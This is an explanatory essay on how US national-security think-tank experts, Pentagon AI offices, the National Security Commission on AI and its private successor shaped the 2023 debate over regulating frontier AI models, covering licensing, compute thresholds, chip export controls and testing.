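# National-security think-tank experts and the US debate on frontier AI in 2023

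## Think tanks, the Pentagon's AI office and the events of 2023

A think tank is a research organisation, usually a private nonprofit, whose staff study public policy and try to influence it from outside government. Among the many in Washington, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concentrate on defence and foreign affairs, while the Brookings Institution covers a wider range of subjects. In 2023, when Congress and the White House became concerned about the most capable AI models, legislators and reporters consulted analysts at these organisations, among others. Several had served in the Defense Department and brought with them ideas about military AI, competition with China and the trade in computer chips.

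### What think tanks produce, and who depends on it

*Introduction to Think Tanks*, a Wellesley College careers guide for students, says the typical expert has a graduate degree and some years in government or international work, writes reports and books, holds events, and testifies when a committee of Congress asks. Policymakers read the reports and attend the events. Experts also brief officials in private, and some later become officials. The guide acknowledges that the work can feel remote from policy because experts do not write the rules. This makes their influence hard to trace. When a think tank's proposal appears in a regulation, the official who drafted the regulation may have taken the idea from the think tank's report or may already have had it.

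Hudson Institute's *Devaluing the Think Tank* describes policymakers' "extraordinary dependence" on think tanks' work. One explanation, in the Institute for China-America Studies' *Think Tanks in the United States* (2016), is that university professors must publish for other scholars, often in theoretical terms that policymakers reportedly find of little use, so committees and news organisations turn to people who write for them. Both publishers are think tanks, so they have little reason to play down their own importance.

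Better evidence comes from *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), in which Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counted the staff that Congress had lost. Congress defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, lost nearly 35 percent of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members, lost more than 27 percent. In a 2016 survey, 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Some recovery had begun before the AI debate. The Government Accountability Office's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 by August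 2023.

Relying on outside advice has drawbacks for Congress. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual" border fence of sensors and cameras that did not work, apparently trusting assurances from Boeing, the contractor. Kornberg and Kinsella warn that outside advice often reflects an ideology or the money of an industry with a stake in the result. Kevin Kosar, who moved from the Congressional Research Service to the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told them that people on the right now come to him because they know where his employer stands. Members of Congress are aware of the problem too. The opening remarks at a hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee included an admission that much outside information comes from people with a particular point of view, which members then have to sort through.

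Kornberg and Kinsella were arguing for more in-house staff in Congress. The Defense Department has far more engineers than any congressional committee, but it was also short of people who understood AI.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outsiders from business, universities and nonprofits that advises the Pentagon's leaders. In October 2016 it recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") on 27 June 2018. Much of the motive was rivalry with China. In Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the analyst Larry Lewis compared China's approach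 to AI with the American approach to the moon landing.

The JAIC's job was to move AI from the laboratory into daily military use. Its first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a different man from the deputy secretary. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his statement to a Senate subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) listed the early projects: forecasting repairs on H-60 helicopters, speeding up rescue and relief after disasters, detecting intruders on defence networks, and sorting intelligence imagery. The imagery work included Project Maven, an older Pentagon effort to apply AI to material from drones and other sensors. The JAIC also coordinated every AI project in the department that cost more than $15 million a year. Shanahan explained that it did not control these projects, since the armed services kept their own budgets and ran their own projects. The centre could offer them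 shared data, common tools and common testing methods.

Testing is the part of this history most relevant to 2023. Test and evaluation is the Defense Department's process for checking that a system works as required before anyone fields it. The JAIC's testing team, led by Jane Pinelis, set out to test the algorithm, the complete system and its performance in operation for every AI product the centre made. For a logistics project, the team bought a "test harness", software that runs competing vendors' models on representative data and measures their accuracy. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that in February 2021 the centre sought contractors to supply testing services to the Defense Department and "the entire U.S. government", under an arrangement with a ceiling of more than $249 million. The ceiling was a limit on spending, so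 it indicates the centre's ambition rather than how much was spent.

Congress and the JAIC's director asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to assess how well prepared the Defense Department was to use AI. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) concluded that the JAIC lacked the authority, resources and visibility to spread AI across the department. They also found that existing testing methods could not ensure the performance and safety of AI systems, especially where a failure could kill. They estimated that most AI built into weapons was more than ten years from wide use.

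Tarraf and colleagues observed in the RAND summary that deep-learning algorithms tend to be highly specific to the application they were designed for. The remark reflects its period, and it was a fair description of the JAIC's portfolio. A tester who knows that a program must predict helicopter repairs can collect repair records and count the errors. There is no comparable set of tasks for testing a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, so the Pentagon would need to extend its methods to cover one.

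The JAIC changed course before that problem became pressing. In late 2020 its second director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, used an event at CSIS, a think tank, to explain that the centre would build fewer products of its own and help the rest of the department become "AI-ready". FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* gives the example of a wildfire-tracking tool that had already passed to the National Guard. On 8 December 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Her follow-up memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the officer's new organisation the JAIC's successor from 1 February 2022. The new organisation took over the JAIC's powers to buy technology and brought AI, data and digital services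 under one senior official.

The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, whereas the JAIC had reported to the department's chief information officer. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, under its research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the department renamed the office again in the autumn of 2026.

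### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time and might have dangerous abilities. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the standard example that year. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the term its best-known definition, which covers models that *could* have abilities sufficient to endanger public safety. They judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such abilities, but argued that regulators should assume the next generation might, because nobody could predict when the abilities would emerge. They excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that had produced more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules when researchers asked it to. The paper's two dozen authors included Tim Fist of CNAS, Anton Korinek of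 Brookings, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not commit anyone to every claim.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, whether from accidents, misuse or people losing control of a system. A model that enabled someone without training to design and make a biological weapon would pose such a risk.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might begin with models trained with more than some very large amount of compute, for instance 10²⁶ FLOP, which was perhaps more than any developer had yet used. That much computation would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a threshold is attractive to regulators because a warehouse of chips is easier to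 find than a dangerous ability in a model. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. For example, an American company must apply to the Commerce Department before it ships certain AI chips to a buyer in China.

In the debate over frontier models, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. A rule on training, for example, would have required OpenAI to get a regulator's approval before it began training GPT-4's successor. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as an option for releasing models and possibly for developing them, but in the same passage they worried about stifling innovation.

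### From October 2022 to October 2023

Six events set the pace.

- On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try.
- On 16 February 2023 the State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of good practice for armed forces.
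- On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate increasingly powerful models.
- On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.

The chip rule came before ChatGPT, and the declaration dealt with armed forces, so Washington was already treating AI as a security matter when the public discovered chatbots. In the spring of 2023, its attention shifted from what armies and rival states might do with AI to what a few American companies were building.

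A day after the May hearing, CNAS (2023) published comments from four of its researchers that reporters were free to quote, and offered interviews. The researchers' views differed. Caleb Withers saw agreement forming around a new regulator, which could handle "large general models that don't have clearly defined end uses". Josh Wallin wanted to know what measurements would decide whether a company needed a licence, and he regretted that the senators had spent so little time on military uses of commercial AI. Michael Depp feared a repeat of social media and cybersecurity, where everyone agreed that a threat existed but not on what it was.

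On the same day, Paul Scharre, a vice president of CNAS, said in NPR's *Congress ponders regulation of powerful emergent A.I. platforms* that licensing the training of very powerful models "probably makes some sense at this point", though he expected Congress to do "not very much". Asked why other countries would accept American rules, he said that training the most powerful models requires specialised chips that depend on US technology, so Washington could withhold them from countries that refused to adopt safety standards.

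Chip controls were already in force against China, and Scharre was suggesting a further use for them. His other proposal, requiring permission to train a civilian model, had no counterpart in the JAIC's work, where the government was the customer and could decline to field a system that failed its tests. For the whole group of experts, it matters which ideas they already had when attention turned to frontier models and which they had to add, partly because this determines whether "pivot" is the right word for what they did in 2023. The word would suit people who took up catastrophic risk because ChatGPT had made it topical, but much less so if their research was under way before November 2022. By the time of the hearing, CNAS already had a project called AI Safety and Stability.

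## How experts moved between the Pentagon, the think tanks and the White House

Paul Scharre, the CNAS vice president who cautiously endorsed licensing in May 2023, came to AI through work on weapons policy. He led an Army Ranger reconnaissance team, served several tours in Iraq, and worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. According to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*, his efforts there led to the department's first policy on how far a weapon may select and attack targets without a human decision. Several other experts in the frontier AI debate had similar histories, though the Pentagon connection is much stronger at CNAS and CSIS than at Brookings.

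### CNAS and the Pentagon's policy staff

Scharre joined CNAS in 2014 and took over its Technology and National Security Program in 2017. In April 2021 he became vice president and director of studies, in charge of the research agenda, publications and research staff (CNAS, 2021). Scharre, a former official who had worked on weapons policy, was therefore managing all of CNAS's research for more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He is still at CNAS, now as executive vice president (CNAS, *Paul Scharre*).

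Robert Work moved between the Pentagon and CNAS at a higher level. A retired Marine colonel, he was undersecretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, then chief executive of CNAS for a year. According to the Department of Defense's *Robert O. Work*, he was confirmed as deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking post, on 30 April 2014. He left in 2017, and that September CNAS (2017) announced his return as a distinguished senior fellow to do research and mentor future national-security leaders. Penn Global's *Distinguished Visiting Fellow Robert Orton Work* lists him as also a visiting fellow in 2018–19 at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for international policy.

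Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, helped run that institute and later became its director. He had also been a part-time senior fellow at CNAS. He began his government career in 2013 on a fellowship at the Pentagon, where he helped draft one of its first directives on autonomous weapons. That account comes from Colin Kahl, undersecretary of defense for policy under President Biden, whom Krueger interviewed for *Rules of Engagement*, a profile in Penn's alumni magazine. Kahl had known Horowitz since teaching him at a debate camp when Horowitz was 15. In that post, Kahl hired Horowitz to run a new office that would look for technologies useful to the armed forces and work out how to adopt them.

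Horowitz went on leave from Penn in April 2022 (Mitovich, 2022, *Perry World House director takes leave of absence*). In July 2023 the Pentagon merged his office with another and made him a deputy assistant secretary. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* credits him with a major role in revising Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapons with autonomous features. Scharre and Horowitz worked on the same area of policy at different times, and both had ties to the same CNAS programme. Horowitz returned to Penn in the summer of 2024 and again directs Perry World House. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and WestExec Advisors' *Michael Horowitz* lists him as a senior adviser to that consultancy.

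### From the JAIC to CNAS and CSIS

The JAIC's first director, Jack Shanahan, handed over the centre on 1 June 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Nand Mulchandani Assumes Role as Acting Director* (2020). He retired that year after 36 years in the military and became an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Martijn Rasser, who then directed the CNAS technology programme, said in ExecutiveGov's *John Shanahan* that Shanahan's appeal was his knowledge of how AI worked in real defence applications. Shanahan had led Project Maven before the JAIC, and few outside experts had comparable experience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* lists him as a fellow at both CNAS and Johns Hopkins University.

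Gregory Allen had first moved in the other direction, from a think tank to the Pentagon. He was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and wrote its report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. In September 2019 he became the JAIC's chief of strategy and communications. In *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, Stevens (2019) wrote for CNAS that Allen was joining a "distinguished group of former CNAS experts" in government, so CNAS evidently saw such appointments as a credit to itself.

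By the time he left, Allen was the JAIC's director of strategy and policy. He had overseen the Pentagon's AI strategy and met officials of foreign militaries, including China's. CSIS (2022) announced on 14 April that he would direct a new AI Governance Project. On 3 April 2023, CSIS (2023) opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with Allen as its founding director. Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, had committed $5 million to the centre. The boom in chatbots may have made Allen's work more prominent, but it cannot explain why CSIS hired him. The centre opened a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, but his project had started more than seven months before ChatGPT came out.

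CSIS was soon close to the Senate's work on AI. Allen recalled in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* that CSIS had hosted Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, when he announced a bipartisan AI initiative. By late 2023, The Wire China was describing Allen as one of Washington's most influential analysts of chip controls against China.

In November 2025 CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta to succeed Allen as director of the AI centre. Mehta came from Google, had overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and before that had worked on technology policy at the White House. Allen announced his departure from CSIS in April 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and now runs Decision Tree Research, a firm he founded to study the geopolitics of technology. The AI centre's direct tie to the JAIC ended when Allen left, but CSIS as a whole has kept its military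 connections. CSIS (2026) chose Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as its chief executive from May 2026.

### Brookings

John Allen, a retired general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan and is no relation of the CSIS analyst, was president of Brookings from 2017 to 2022. He left before ChatGPT appeared, and his military past is weak evidence about the research of an institution with many economists on its staff. Chris Meserole, who directed the Brookings AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, left to become the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded this industry body to work on the safety of their most capable models.

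Brookings held its main discussion of frontier AI regulation that autumn in a webinar on 14 September 2023, run by its Economic Studies programme rather than its defence scholars. According to the Brookings transcript, Anton Korinek moderated it. He and one of the speakers, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, helped write the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the event's title began with the same words.

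Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, spoke first. He has a degree in computer science and is a retired Air Force Reserve colonel. He sorted the AI that Congress should care about by the harm it could do. Some could destroy the world, for example if a machine could launch nuclear weapons by itself or if terrorists learned from a chatbot how to make a virus. Some could kill individuals, as self-driving cars already had. He thought the hardest kind to regulate was AI that harmed society without killing anyone, such as biased software for hiring or facial recognition.

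Lieu wanted a commission of experts to recommend what to regulate, and he cited an earlier commission on military AI as a precedent. His own bill on facial recognition had taken more than two years to prepare, so he did not believe Congress could write a law for each harmful use. Regulators could work on the subject every day and correct a mistake without another act of Congress. He was "agnostic" about whether to create one new AI agency or give existing agencies stronger powers. He was also unsure that a government register of the most advanced models would add much, because he said so few companies could afford to train them that everyone already knew who they were.

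Hadfield disagreed with him on that point. She argued that no one should be able to sell or use the largest models unless the developer had registered them with a national agency and disclosed their training data, size, known abilities and test results. A list of companies would contain none of that. The government could also withdraw a registration, for instance if a developer supplied a model to a prohibited user. Hadfield expected licensing to follow eventually, but thought regulators did not yet know what conditions to put in a licence.

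Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, organised the May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For the next few years he worried most about malicious use and competition between developers. He argued that each company might prefer to move more carefully but would lose ground to less scrupulous rivals if it slowed down alone, and that common rules would remove this disadvantage.

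Adam Thierer of R Street, another think tank, was the event's main opponent of new controls. He feared an "all-out war on computation", with licences, surveillance and restrictions on chips, and he doubted that China or Russia would honour an international agreement. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept building them. He also asked how Washington could control an open model such as Falcon-180B, which developers in the United Arab Emirates had just released. He thought the 434 federal agencies already had plenty of authority over the uses of AI, from medical devices to drones.

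When Thierer cited the number of top supercomputers in China, Hendrycks answered that the figures presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors, which matter little for AI, and that the United States dominated the kind that matters. He addressed the point about hardware but not the one about Falcon, since chip controls cannot restrict a model that anyone can already download. The two sides were closer on disclosure. Thierer accepted some forms of registration and transparency, but he wanted to know exactly what companies would have to reveal and how they would protect trade secrets.

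By September 2023, economists, a legal scholar and the head of an AI safety group had put catastrophic risk on the agenda at Brookings. Few of them could be called national-security experts, and the event is little evidence that Pentagon veterans brought the subject to Brookings.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and other technologies that affect national security, sent people directly to the White House. Jason Matheny, its founding director, held several senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022. Tarun Chhabra, who had been a fellow at CSET and Brookings, joined the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, the director of CSET's CyberAI project, to help write the administration's AI policy.

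The terms of Buchanan's appointment became public in April 2026 through the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which used records a reporter had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He had joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that allows federal agencies to borrow people with scarce skills from universities and some other organisations. The borrowed expert does government work but stays on the home institution's payroll, and normally returns there when the assignment ends.

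Records show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits while he advised the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so the public bore the cost rather than Georgetown or its donors. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz had objected more broadly that people on such assignments might serve their organisations' funders. Reimbursement does not rule this out, because someone who expects to return to an employer may have reason to keep its goodwill. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

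When the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Buchanan was at the White House and Horowitz was at the Pentagon. Scharre and Allen were outside government and could comment in public. Matheny had also left the White House, and he now heads RAND. The experts whom reporters quoted most readily in 2023 therefore did not necessarily have the most say over policy. A count of press interviews or congressional hearings would miss much of what Buchanan and Horowitz did.

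### What the experts brought with them

Krueger rightly presents Lauren Kahn's career as a credit to Penn, but it also shows how small this circle was. As a Penn undergraduate, Kahn did research for Horowitz, and through Perry World House she became a research assistant to Derek Chollet, a foreign-policy adviser. When she later worked at the Pentagon, Chollet was chief of staff to the secretary of defense, and she could drop in on him. A junior analyst with a good idea could reach the secretary's closest aide without going through several layers of officials. In 2025 Kahn was a CSET analyst on assignment to the Pentagon office that Horowitz had led.

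Experts who had been officials also knew how to turn an idea into something a department could use. Kahl told Krueger that the autonomous-weapons policy sounds "super bureaucratic" but amounts to an instruction to the whole Defense Department. A think-tank report has no such force. Someone who has drafted a directive knows which offices must agree to it and what wording they can carry out. Sasha Baker, Horowitz's direct superior, praised him for building relationships with the budget, strategy and purchasing staff, who all had to cooperate before new equipment could reach soldiers.

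Experts also brought practical experience from government to the think tanks. In *Advanced Technology*, Allen told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that his views drew on his three years at the JAIC as well as his later research. One of his examples was a JAIC project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect forged video and audio. Former officials at think tanks may lose all access to secret documents, because a security clearance only makes a person eligible to read them and access also depends on a current official need. They still remember which problems worried the department and have a sense of whom to ask about them.

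It is harder to establish whether any of this changed policy. The dates of someone's jobs show that he could have influenced a decision, but not that he tried to or that his view prevailed. Officials also tend to hire people whose opinions they already know and like. Kahl said he thought of Horowitz first because Horowitz had studied how new technology transforms armies. If Kahl already wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, the appointment may have been as much a result of that policy as a cause of it. Many of the career details also come from employers' announcements and an alumni magazine, whose writers have good reason to make a person's influence sound large.

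The Political Declaration of February 2023 on military AI is the clearest case of an idea that moved with its author, though accounts of its origin differ. Krueger writes that Horowitz wrote it, but gives him a title that, according to DefenseScoop, he received only in July. Horowitz (2024), in *Perry World House Q&A*, made a smaller claim, saying that an article he had written with a research fellow after a workshop at Perry World House was "one of the inspirations" for the declaration. The article came before his Pentagon appointment, so the idea must have existed outside government first. Only a comparison of the article and the declaration can show how much of the idea survived in the final text.

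## The National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021, was a recent precedent for the commission of AI experts that Congressman Ted Lieu proposed. Its final report came out in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, so it records what many national-security experts thought about AI safety before the public took an interest. Much of the commission's staff then moved to a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP).

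### How the commission worked

Congress created the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy law to which legislators often attach proposals because it almost always passes. Section 1051 of the act passed in 2018, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, made the commission an independent body within the executive branch. A slide in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes its task as finding ways to advance AI for the country's security and defence, with a final report due in October 2020. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the law also required it to examine the risks of military use, ethical concerns and "the future evolution of AI".

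Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive and then its executive chairman, chaired the commission. From 2016 to 2020 he also led the Defense Innovation Board, whose advice anticipated the JAIC. Robert Work of CNAS, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, among the members. VentureBeat reported that four others were senior figures at large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

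Moore and Horvitz abstained on two of the 16 chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. One covered the technical foundations for AI across the Defense Department, and the other called for substantial new public investment in AI research and computing. Their employers sold cloud computing and could have gained from both.

Yll Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, had been chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, one of President Trump's national security advisers. His *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges that government departments lent him civilian and military staff. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Jack Shanahan among the outside contributors. The list does not show who worked on which chapter, so it cannot be used to attribute any particular recommendation to them.

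The commission issued recommendations every quarter. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, it explained that the budget and authorisation timetable for 2020 offered opportunities it would miss if it waited for the final report, by then planned for March 2021. A committee can act at once on a recommendation that arrives while it is still writing the year's defence bill, but must wait a year if the bill has already passed. A second batch of 35 recommendations went to Congress on 22 July 2020, according to MeriTalk, and covered subjects from research inside the Defense Department to controls on emerging technology.

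The commission also drafted legislation and executive orders. Given only a recommendation to "improve testing", a congressional aide has to work out which official must do what, and by when. Draft text specifies this, and the aide can copy it into a bill or amend it. The commissioners also had a receptive audience. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair welcomed four of them as members of "a commission created by this committee". The legislators who had asked for the advice would also help write the next defence act.

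After the final report, Bajraktari said that the commission would spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the JAIC to put its main recommendations into effect. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* says that the specific aim was to get proposals into the next authorisation act. Think tanks rarely combine a legal mandate, borrowed officials and time set aside to promote the results. The commission also had to work more openly than think tanks do. It streamed five meetings online, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for public comment and answered more than two dozen freedom-of-information requests.

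### What became law

In its preface, the commission wrote that Congress had adopted "a number of our recommendations" in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, but it did not say how many. A reliable count would require comparing each recommendation with the enacted text and deciding how much had survived. That would partly be a matter of judgement, since Congress can order a study of an idea instead of carrying it out, and several groups may have asked for the same provision. Any total from the commission itself would also be an assessment of its own success.

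The commission's final report urged the president to create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to write a national technology strategy. In 2022 members of Congress introduced bills for the council and for a companion office to analyse foreign competition, and senators introduced another bill for the office in 2023. SCSP's *Generative AI* (2023), published that September, still recommended both. Two and a half years after the final report, the council had not become law, despite the commission's prominence and the proposal's sponsors in Congress.

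### What the commission meant by safe AI

The commission's main term for safety was "justified confidence". NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* explains that the phrase comes from an international engineering standard, under which people need good grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. An officer might accept a fairly error-prone program for sorting old photographs but demand far better evidence for one that picks out targets. The commission wanted the people in charge of each system to decide how much confidence was enough for its use.

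The commission's argument for caution also supported faster adoption. It argued that if AI systems often failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would stop funding them. In the executive summary, the commissioners insisted that the United States "must act now to field AI systems". They saw testing as a way to do that without a failure that would discredit the whole effort.

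The commission described current systems as brittle near the limits of their competence and found those limits hard to predict. It recommended designs that would contain failures. One part of a system would check incoming data, another would check results before passing them on, and a monitor would watch for anomalies. The commission also suggested labeling each system with the narrow task for which developers had designed and tested it, and testing it again whenever someone used it in a different setting.

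The commission reached much the same conclusion about testing as the RAND researchers who had assessed the Pentagon's readiness for AI. It said existing methods could not show that an AI system would perform as intended, particularly when it interacted with people and other machines, and that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing. It recommended that the Defense Department test continuously and make testing tools available to all its branches, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish performance measures and tools and keep them up to date.

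The commission's remaining advice dealt with staffing and accountability. Only the Defense Department had an official dedicated to responsible AI. At other national-security agencies, part-time volunteers typically did the work. The commission wanted a senior, full-time official in each agency and armed service, along with audits, a way for staff to report irresponsible development, and an appeals process for people affected by AI systems.

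The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, welcomed several of these safeguards but thought they did not go far enough. In *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021), EPIC objected that the commission had proposed no substantive limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact. The commission had instead suggested a task force to recommend legal restrictions. Most of the commission's safety advice would change how agencies bought, tested and supervised AI, and very little of it would forbid particular uses.

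### Weapons, nuclear launch and rivals

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if developers tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use. Once someone had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the later steps by itself. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one underwater, where conditions change less and fewer people are at risk.

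The full chapter gives three reasons for rejecting a ban. Governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. They could not verify compliance unless foreign inspectors could examine a weapon's code at short notice, which no state was likely to allow. NSCAI also argued that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a ban would mainly restrain democracies. The commission was open to regulating particular kinds of weapon if verification became possible, and it recommended research into verification.

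It also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. This seems to conflict with its finding that existing tests were inadequate for AI. The two claims are compatible if "procedures" means the legal reviews and senior approval that the Pentagon requires before development and again before fielding. But officials who approve a weapon rely on test results, so their approval offers little protection if the tests are poor.

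Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception to the commission's reluctance to impose limits. The commission asked the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could reduce fear, because a government that believed its rivals had kept humans in control would have less reason to automate its own launch decisions. AI could still help with early warning, for instance by comparing data from several sensors to rule out a false alarm.

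The commission called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its description better fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Reassurance changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A pledge can help in an assurance game, but only if the other side believes it. The commission's own evidence was discouraging. It cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and it noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make the commitment.

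The commission accepted unverifiable promises on nuclear launch but not on autonomous weapons. The most plausible reason is that human control of nuclear launch was already American policy, so the pledge would take nothing away from the armed forces even if Russia and China broke theirs, while a weapons ban would. The commission also proposed adding AI to existing security talks with Russia and opening an equivalent channel with China, with the same broad aim of avoiding accidental escalation.

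### The missing subject

None of the 16 chapters summarised in NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about general-purpose models. An introductory essay, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, discusses them briefly. It notes that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems able to write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and cites the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. A short item on more general AI follows, but it describes AI's abilities to date as "narrow and deep".

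This emphasis was reasonable in 2021. Congress had asked about national security and defence, and the Pentagon was buying programs to predict helicopter repairs and sort images. GPT-3 wrote fluently but made obvious mistakes, and gave officials little reason to think that a commercial language model might soon help someone make a weapon. Even in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that models on the market did not yet appear to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. A 2021 proposal to license the training of such models would have addressed a danger for which there was almost no evidence.

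But the commission could have paid more attention without proposing licences, and its mandate included the future evolution of AI. In a footnote, it listed among the limitations of machine learning that models "are trained to solve narrow tasks" and do not generalise to related ones. The GPT-3 paper was already evidence against this assumption, because its main finding was that a single model could attempt many tasks, including translation and arithmetic, after seeing a few examples in its instructions. A label naming the one task developers had tested a system for would be of little use for such a model.

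In a draft released in January 2021, NSCAI also observed that the need for computing power and data was putting leading research beyond the reach of many universities and small companies. It treated this as a problem of competition and access. But the same trend meant that a few firms would build the most capable systems and that the government, which was not their customer, would have no routine way to test them. The commission could easily have recommended monitoring those firms' models, and doing so would have been reasonable on the evidence then available.

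### From public commission to private project

The commission was due to close in 2021. According to AI Today (2025), the team wanted to stay together, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested a model. In the 1950s he had directed the Special Studies Project, for which Nelson Rockefeller brought together experts from business, the armed forces and universities to advise the country on its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Schmidt took up the idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021 that the new organisation, SCSP, was funded by the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a family nonprofit, and was a company within it. Schmidt was also an investor in military AI, and a spokesperson said that lawyers would monitor possible conflicts of interest.

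The commission's leaders moved to SCSP. Schmidt became its chair and Bajraktari its chief executive, and Work joined the board of advisers. Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, and Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, also joined the board. The 2021 defence act, which contained some of the commission's recommendations, is named after Thornberry.

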